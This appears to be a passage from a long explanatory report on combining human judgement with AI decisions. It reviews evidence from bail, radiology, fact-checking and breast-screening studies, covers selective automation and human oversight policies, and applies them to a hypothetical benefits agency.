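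Judges' sentencing decisions are also hard to evaluate because judges consider deterrence and what the offender deserves, as well as risk. A decision that looks like a bad prediction may have had another purpose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*. Bail is easier to study because the law often limits the judge to considering the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

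### One judge in Wisconsin and 62 in another city

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real bail hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, for which the arrested person must deposit money, and release on a signature. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and eight or so facts about the person's criminal record and current case to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. A single judge held the hearings, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

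The Gazette also reports that the judge rejected 30% of the recommendations. That figure fits only the cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, where the judge's decision differed from it 30.1% of the time, according to counts in the preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). When the judge did see the recommendation, the figure was 24.5%, so the advice had some influence. But it hardly changed how often the judge demanded cash bail, which was in about 25% of cases in both groups.

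The advice did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge.

Whether the judge or the tool was better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the outcome measured is new crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of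 their method, and the final analysis is still to come.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a conclusion much more favourable to the algorithm. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where every judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

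Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if the court had released the same share of each judge's defendants, but chosen those with the lowest risk scores. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the alternative was to release the 80% with the lowest scores. They couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would hold, and the outcomes of those releases show how such defendants behave. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

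The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges had similar politics and experience, but the worse ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After they heard that a defendant in an unrelated case had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to the chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether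 the defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm considered.

The two studies can both be right, because they ask different questions of different courts.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1 | 62 |
| What the study varies | Whether the judge sees the advice | Which judge gets the case |
| What it compares | Judge with advice, judge without it, tool alone | Judge with advice, algorithm alone |
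| How strict the algorithm is | As strict as its own recommendations | As strict as the judge it is compared with |
| When the judge decides | At the hearing | Usually before the hearing, from a written report |

Strictness probably matters most. In Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Some of the tool's unnecessary demands for bail therefore came from the threshold its designers set, and it might still have ranked people well by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by making the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so their result is only about ranking. A court that adopts a tool also gets its threshold, unless it asks for a different one.

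Their judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They usually decided from the report before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. The judge in Dane County may have heard more, or may have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city, so we can't tell from this one judge how judges in general would do.

The Wisconsin trial has the stronger design because it was deliberately randomized. Angelova and colleagues had to assume that their trend lines were right and that judges cared only about the misconduct the law told them to consider, though their results held up when they varied both assumptions. Their study provides better evidence on how much judges differ. A court might want to let its best judges override freely and restrict the others, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise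 to identify the best ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing judges with an algorithm does not show how well judges would decide with the algorithm's advice. They describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure assumes that courts would follow the algorithm. In Virginia, research found that the risk scores given to judges for sentencing lost influence over time. An agency that buys a system because of such a simulation, but uses it only to advise officers, should not expect the same benefit.

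### Doctors with an AI's opinion

Medicine allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can show many doctors the same past case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an image classifier from 2019. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

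The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history did improve it. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction and their opinion as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

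A simplified example shows why the second error does harm. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a faint shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist 80% sure the disease is present, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%, based on the same shadow. If both estimates rest only on that shadow, the AI's adds no information and the right answer is still 80%. If they rested on separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will count the same ambiguous shadow twice, become too confident, and may order treatment as a result.

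In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, while ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. They calculate that for most patients it would be best if either a radiologist or the AI decided alone, depending on the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

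Trials with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and justify their diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with ordinary reference sources, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

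In their next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided what to do for a patient, such as which tests to order and how to treat them. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way. The pair therefore beat the doctor alone only in the second trial, and did not clearly beat the model alone in either.

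Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and recorded the relevant findings. That is a large part of a doctor's job, so the trials favour the model more than a hospital ward would. But GPT-4 is several generations behind current models, so the scores for the model alone are probably lower than a current system would get. Neither trial therefore shows which arrangement is best for a hospital now.

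### When a person makes advice more appealing

A person can also affect what happens after the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice. Some of the advice came from an AI alone, and the rest came from a human banker who saw the AI's advice and had the final say.

The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, despite the fear that bankers would make it worse by overriding the AI. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier investments, and they ended up better off financially as a result.

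*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* finds that the banker's presence mostly made the advice more emotionally appealing. A press release from HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, attributes this to greater "decision comfort". The paper's additional analyses and online experiment do not support the explanation that customers expected better advice from a person and an AI together.

This is a benefit when the advice is good. If the AI had recommended bad investments and the banker had let them through, the same appeal would presumably have led more customers to lose money. An organisation that measures only how many people accept its decisions could therefore mistake reassurance for accuracy. At the benefits agency, a claimant may be less likely to dispute a debt if an officer has signed the letter, whether or not the officer found errors in the system's figures. The agency should measure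 accuracy separately from claimants' willingness to accept its decisions.

### A test the benefits agency could run

The agency could begin with a random sample of claims, including some that the system did not flag, so that it can also find overpayments the system missed. The system records a recommendation for every claim in the sample, but the officer sees it only for claims chosen at random. Senior staff who know neither the recommendation nor the officer's decision then investigate each claim fully to establish whether there was an overpayment.

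Comparing the pair with the system alone takes fairly little work, because their decisions differ only where an officer overrides the system. If officers see 1,000 recommendations and override 100, senior staff need to investigate only those 100 claims. That would give q, the share of overrides that are correct, to within about 10 percentage points, and the difference in accuracy to within about 2. An officer who is right on 70 of 100 overrides has almost certainly helped, but 52 would be too close to half to tell.

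Comparing officers who see the recommendation with officers who don't takes many more claims, because the two groups handle different claims. If about 80% of decisions are right, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes roughly 1,370 claims in each group. At half an hour per claim, the 2,740 claims would take 1,370 hours. The four officers together have 480 hours a month for checking claims, so they would need almost three months, not counting the time senior staff need to investigate the claims. A trial with 100 claims in each group would be easy to arrange, but its margin of error would be about 11 points, so it could miss any difference that is likely to exist.

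The agency could do fewer investigations by giving each claim to two officers, only one of whom sees the recommendation. Senior staff would then need to investigate only the claims on which the two disagreed. The officers should swap roles from claim to claim, so that the test does not compare a better officer with a worse one.

The agency should also look at the overrides by type of claim. Officers might correct many of the system's mistakes about self-employed people but overturn many of its correct decisions about everyone else. The pair and the system would then perform equally well on average, although the agency could do better than either by having officers decide the claims of self-employed people and the system decide the rest.

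## Choosing which cases to automate and which to send to people

An agency can let an AI system decide the claims it handles well and send the rest to officers, which researchers call selective automation. The agency has to sort the claims before anyone knows the right answers. The best choice for each claim depends partly on whether an officer would do better than the system, so the obvious method of automating the claims on which the system is most confident can send the wrong ones to officers. For example, an officer might do better than the system on a claim where it is 90% sure, but no better on one where it is only 60% sure.

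### Comparing the AI with a person who sees its score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a rule for choosing which yes-or-no decisions to automate and which to send to people. The AI gives each case a probability x that the answer is yes, for example that a statement is true. These probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true. Designers can usually calibrate them by comparing past scores with the right answers and adjusting the scale.

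If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. It is right 95% of the time at a score of 0.95, and also at 0.05, where it answers no. At 0.5 it does no better than a coin toss. V(x) is how often a person who sees the score x decides correctly. To get the most decisions right, the designer should follow this rule:

automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise, give it to a person

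Someone who used the AI's score perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they would follow the score unless they had good reason not to. Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people use the score poorly, though it can save time elsewhere.

To estimate V, a designer shows people the scores for a sample of cases and records how often they are right at each score. The resulting curve also predicts how accurate people would be with less information about the scores. Suppose half the statements score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and people are right 75% of the time at either score. If the designer hides the scores and tells people only that half the statements are true, their accuracy should fall to V(0.5), which might be 62%. When the curve is bowl-shaped like this, showing people the exact score works best. Hiding it can work better if the curve has a different shape, for example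 because people stop making an effort when the AI seems certain.

These predictions assume that V stays the same whatever the designer automates or reveals. A person who sees 0.7 must do equally well whether that is the AI's exact score for the case or an average over cases that scored 0.5 and 0.9. This fails if people react differently to "70%" and "probably true". It also fails if the person and the AI have the same information. In an extreme example from the paper, the person always has exactly the AI's information, so they are right half the time when the AI's own score is 0.5, but always right when the 0.5 they see is an average of cases scored 0 and 1. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray as the AI is closer to this example than a fact-checker who can search the web.

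### Five ways to check a fact

Agarwal and his co-authors tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 people online to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a score from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The model had no web access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone at 73.3%, but they were right about different statements. When the AI's score was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the score was 0.5.

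In September 2024 the researchers gave 2,000 new participants 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
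| People decide everything and see one of three scores, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without a score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating the high-confidence cases and showing people the score on the rest was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the exact score, and 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. It also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as taking no time.

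Showing the score on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People learn little from a score between 0.33 and 0.69. Showing the score helped much more when people had to decide every case, and three levels then worked as well as exact numbers. An organisation that must keep people in every decision may therefore not need an elaborate display.

The largest prediction error was for people without a score, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, which would slightly violate their assumption. The error did not change which arrangement was best.

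Participants underused the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while eliminating distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment trusted the AI too little. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do, so an agency should find out which mistake its officers make before training them to correct it. Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, also suggests that developers could train an AI to focus on information that people are not already using (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*).

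The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model, with web access. Sol alone matched the database's answers on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best mix of automation and human decisions would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. If people judged every statement after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

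This estimate combines Sol's scores with the curve from 2024, without a new experiment on people, who might follow a model more readily if they know it is better. The researchers also rechecked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 the database was wrong or ambiguous, so people may have even less to add. But a model could check the statements in this study by searching the web. The best reason to expect benefits officers to stay useful for longer is that they can phone a claimant and learn something the system cannot find out.

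In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that AI assistance helped people more when it gave them evidence instead of a score. They had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. On those 280, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%.

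Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because people could still use them to reach their own conclusion.

Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold after seeing which ones worked best on the same sentences, which makes the mix look a little better than it is. The gain also depended on several people checking each sentence, while usually only one officer checks a benefits claim. When they repeated the experiment with people who had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output made people less accurate. V can therefore change as people gain experience, so an organisation has to keep measuring it.

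### Three bands of claims

The benefits agency can use the same method without estimating a whole curve. It could sort its 10,000 monthly claims into bands by the system's confidence, then test both the system and its officers on a sample from each band.

| System's confidence | Claims | System alone is right | Officer who sees the score is right | System's mistakes | Officers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
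| High | 6,000 | 98% | 95% | 120 | 300 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 85% | 86% | 375 | 350 |
| Low | 1,500 | 60% | 75% | 600 | 375 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 89.05% | 89.75% | 1,095 | 1,025 |

If the agency automates only the high-confidence claims, it makes 120 + 350 + 375 = 845 mistakes and gets 91.55% right. That is more accurate than automating or reviewing every claim, and it leaves 4,000 claims for people to review.

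Four thousand proper checks of half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, and the officers have 480. They should start with the low-confidence claims, where checking prevents the most mistakes per hour. Checking all of those would take 750 hours and prevent 225 mistakes, or one for every 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking the middle band would take 1,250 hours and prevent 25, or one for every 50 hours. The agency should therefore automate the middle band too, even though officers are slightly more accurate there, unless it has another reason to involve an officer.

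The officers have time for only 960 of the 1,500 low-confidence claims. If the system decided the other 540, the agency would decide 90.49% of all claims correctly, but 216 of those 540 decisions would be wrong. Changing someone's payment on that basis would be hard to defend. The agency could hire more officers, or leave those payments as they are until an officer can review the claims.

A real agency won't know the accuracy of each band when it starts. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm for organisations that can make only a fixed number of human checks and don't know on which tasks the AI is unreliable. The algorithm uses the results of earlier checks to direct later ones to where they seem most needed.

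### When one mistake is worse than another

So far we have counted every mistake equally. Suppose the system would stop payment on 1,000 of the 6,000 high-confidence claims and continue payment on the other 5,000, and is right 98% of the time in both groups. It would then wrongly stop 20 payments and miss 100 overpayments.

Officers who reviewed the 1,000 stops would be right on 95% of them. Suppose they cancel 15 of the 20 wrong stops but also 45 correct ones. They make 50 mistakes where the system made 20, so a designer who counts only accuracy would leave the officers out. But a wrongly stopped payment can make someone lose their home. If the agency treats a wrong stop as five times as bad as a missed overpayment, the automatic stops do 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm. The officers' decisions do 70, with 5 × 5 = 25 from the remaining wrong stops and 45 from missed overpayments. The officers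 should then review every stop, while the system continues the other 5,000 payments by itself.

This change lowers overall accuracy from 91.55% to 91.25% and adds 1,000 reviews. On these figures, it is worth making if a wrongly stopped payment is more than three times as bad as a missed overpayment.

Some systems have this asymmetry built in. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes software that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatments in advance. The software recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a person, so it never recommends a refusal.

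If the agency automates the whole high-confidence band, no officer will see the system's 120 mistakes. The 20 people whose payments stop will probably complain, but the 100 whom the agency overpays probably won't. Some won't know they are being overpaid, so their debts will grow until somebody notices.

The agency can look for these mistakes by having officers check a random 200 of the 6,000 claims each month, which would take 100 hours. The sample should contain about four mistakes at an error rate of 2% and about twelve at 6%, so a serious decline would show up quickly. However, officers are right on 95% of these claims and the system is right on 98%, so the officers' decisions can't be the standard for judging the system. Senior staff should investigate the claims on which the officer and the system disagree, probably about 14 of the 200. This will still miss mistakes that both make.

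### Teaching the system whom to ask

One claim can be much harder for an officer than another with the same confidence score. Suppose the system's confidence is 80% for both a self-employed builder's claim and one that involves a foreign pension. Officers get 90% of builders' claims right, because they can ask for invoices, but only 70% of foreign pension claims. A confidence threshold would treat the two claims alike, but a method called learning to defer would send the builder's claim to an officer and leave the pension claim to the system.

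Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed the training method on which much later work builds. It uses past cases for which the designer has both the right answer and the expert's answer. The system learns to predict the answer and, at the same time, to choose who decides. Let r be 1 if it passes a case to the expert and 0 if it keeps it. Training aims to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

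(1 − r) × [AI is wrong] + r × [expert is wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The quantity therefore counts the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Because it jumps between 0 and 1, ordinary training methods can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute that leads to the same best rule, which is to defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's.

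Agarwal and colleagues object that such methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed, although people decide differently once they know how the system has sorted the cases. In their experiment, participants who were given the lowest traffic-light score were right 73% of the time. Predicting their accuracy from how people judged the same kind of statements without a score would have given 61%, while predicting it from V gave 73%.

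People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks the expert's recent performance and takes more cases when the expert seems tired. In an image-labelling test, it was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that did not account for time. The experts in that test were simulations based on three real people. Replaying those people's actual answers gave similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance.

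*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how many cases a person has already handled. Each case it passes on makes the person a little less reliable later, so it may do better to decide a moderately hard case itself and save the person for a harder one. These experts were simulated too, with performance curves taken from psychological research, so neither system has yet been shown to manage a real officer's workload.

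Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to an expert cannot detect when that expert has recovered. They also warn that employers could use records of people's mistakes to monitor them, and recommend using the records only to decide who gets the next case.

A designer can also divide a single case between AI and people. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and broke the reviews down into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model assessed all ten aspects of each paper, and a formula chose which ones also needed a human judgement. With human judgements on only three aspects, a model could predict a paper's average score about as well as with all ten. The three were whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the paper was, and how significant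 it was.

The formula picks aspects where human judgements vary in ways the AI can't predict and where that variation affects the final score. This worked better than picking the aspects where the AI and people disagreed most. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the disagreement is large, but subtracting two corrects it without asking a person.

The result would probably be weaker in practice. Tan and colleagues had no separate human scores for the ten aspects, so they used a language model to extract aspect scores from the same written reviews that came with the scores they were predicting. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still provided most of the benefit of all ten.

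The formula never selected ethics because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, and an aspect that rarely comes up can't explain much of the variation in scores, however important it is when it does. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance that people will always judge certain aspects. At the benefits agency, one might be whether the claimant could have noticed the agency's mistake. This may change the outcome in only a few cases, but it determines whether the care worker whom a clerk overpaid has to repay the money.

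### Breast screening with one reader or two

Selective automation usually takes some cases away from people entirely, but a large Swedish trial of breast screening kept a radiologist on every case and used AI to decide whether to add a second. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

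*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
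| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, while the number of detected cancers rose and false alarms did not increase.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are ones that screening missed or that grew quickly, so a fall in their number would suggest that the extra detections were useful. The number was 12% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result did meet the trial's goal of showing that AI would not increase these cancers by more than 20%.

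Gommers and colleagues tested AI that both chose the number of readers and helped them detect cancers, so their trial can't separate the two effects. Reading most mammograms once instead of twice would not by itself find more cancers. The improvement probably came from the help with detection, or from the extra care radiologists may have taken with mammograms that scored 10.

This is the strongest evidence for any arrangement in this section, because it comes from real patients and includes what happened to them afterwards. The benefits agency would find the arrangement hard to copy, because it doesn't have enough officers to give every claim even one proper check. Swedish screening started with two readers, so the AI could save work and still leave one.

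### How the sorting goes wrong

A system can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about some groups of people. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 high-confidence claims come from self-employed people, and the system is right on 89% of those claims and 99% of the rest. It makes 66 mistakes on the self-employed claims and 54 on the others, so it is still right on 98% of the whole band. But more than half the mistakes fall on a tenth of the claims, and if officers are right on 95% of the self-employed claims, they would do better than the system there. The agency can detect this only by checking accuracy separately for each group.

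The sorting can also treat groups differently even when the scores are accurate. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine systems that withhold uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker. Lenders often have less data on people from groups they have served badly, so the AI's predictions about them are less certain. These applicants would more often wait for a loan officer to decide unaided, while others with similar finances would get a faster and more consistent decision. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show uncertain predictions with a warning, though they accept that this may not produce better decisions.

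A group can also be worse off when the system decides more of its cases. If the system is confidently wrong about unusual research or foreign-sounding job titles, nobody will review the cases that most need a person. The agency should therefore record, for each group, how often the system decides, how long people wait and how often each kind of mistake happens. The company Anterior compares groups by their total error rate, which combines false approvals and unnecessary escalations. Two groups could have the same total even if one mostly received false approvals and the other mostly faced delays from unnecessary escalations.

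New kinds of case are dangerous because a system may not detect that they are new. Suppose the rules change in April so that rent from a lodger no longer counts as income. A system trained on earlier claims will keep stopping payments to people with lodgers, and its confidence scores will be just as high. The agency knows about this change, so it can send every claim with a lodger to an officer until it has retested the system. The agency will need the random checks to catch unannounced changes.

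The software may also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the program from the Swedish trial on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version is better at flagging these cancers, but a score of 10 no longer means quite the same thing. A clinic that updates the program but keeps the old cut-off changes which women get a second reader, perhaps without realising it.

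Finally, selective automation leaves officers with the harder claims. Once the system takes the 6,000 high-confidence claims, officers get 82% of the remaining claims right, compared with almost 90% when they reviewed everything. They are as good as before on each kind of claim, but a manager who looks only at overall accuracy may conclude that they have got worse and automate more. Their accuracy on each kind of claim may then fall too, because hard claims take longer than the average half hour and are more tiring. New officers would also have no straightforward claims to learn from.

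If the agency mixes the random sample of 200 high-confidence claims into the officers' ordinary work without marking them, officers keep seeing what a normal claim looks like, and the agency can keep comparing the officers with the system on the same claims. The agency should also decide beforehand what error rate in the sample would make it stop automating the band, especially if the system's decisions set off other processes.

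## Making human review work

Once the benefits agency has chosen which claims its officers will judge, the officers still have to catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists doubted that people could do this well long before AI made decisions about benefits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves the operators to do the remaining tasks and monitor the machine. The operators then have to judge whether the machine is doing its job well, even though the company installed it because it does that job better than they do. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because when a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does it faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

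The benefits officers have a milder version of the problem. They have to look for the facts when they decide a claim alone, but they can approve a recommendation without looking for them.

### Policies that ask for the impossible

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others rely on officials to depart from the algorithm when they see fit. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official can override the algorithm, understands it, and considers other information.

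Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Someone who signs off on every output can satisfy the first approach. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overridden recommendations to release people. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people still defer to automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them.

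According to Green, ineffective oversight also does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to front-line staff. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the score. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all. The court also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it changes sentences, and then a warning is not a sufficient safeguard.

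Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in public, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval before using it.

### What Green and Chen's experiments found

Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments with Yiling Chen of Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. The score was about as accurate as the scores that courts use. They then paid 554 people online, with a bonus for accuracy, to estimate how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw each defendant's score.

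People who saw the score made less accurate estimates than the score did alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it was.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's estimates of the same defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

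Suppose people estimate a 30% risk on their own, the score is 50%, and people who see the score estimate 42%. The score's influence is the 12-point difference between the two estimates divided by the 20-point difference between the score and the first estimate, or 0.6. It would be 0 if people ignored the score and 1 if they adopted it. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants. The score did not use race, but participants could see the defendant's race, as judges can, so testing the score alone would have missed this bias.

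The participants were not judges, and they made predictions instead of deciding whom to release. Real judges may fail in other ways. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consult a risk score, which recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share whom judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, then fell back towards its old level.

### The reply that better jobs make better reviewers

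One reply to Green is that organisations have mostly given reviewers badly designed jobs. Faas and colleagues, who ran the workshops on checking AI-marked tests, use four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, control over their own conduct (which a tired person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can influence all four. Faas and colleagues add twelve design considerations based on research into what makes work satisfying, but they did not test whether reviewers with better-designed screens catch more errors.

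Human review sometimes works. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which heart specialists worked with a language model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. When cardiologists oversaw the model, they usually spotted such statements, and the combination made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any false statements the cardiologists missed, and they described many of those they found as mild. Still, the trial is evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee AI, as is the record of child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who caught some of their tool's wrong scores.

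In both cases the reviewers already knew the work and could compare the AI's output with original records. Green's critique is right about policies that only require a person to be present. Whether redesigning the reviewer's job can fix the problem depends on why the review fails.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer may demand money because the system flagged a claim, even though the file shows no debt. Or the officer may miss an overpayment because the system did not flag it, much as the hiring managers in the British regulator's study barely looked at candidates with low scores.

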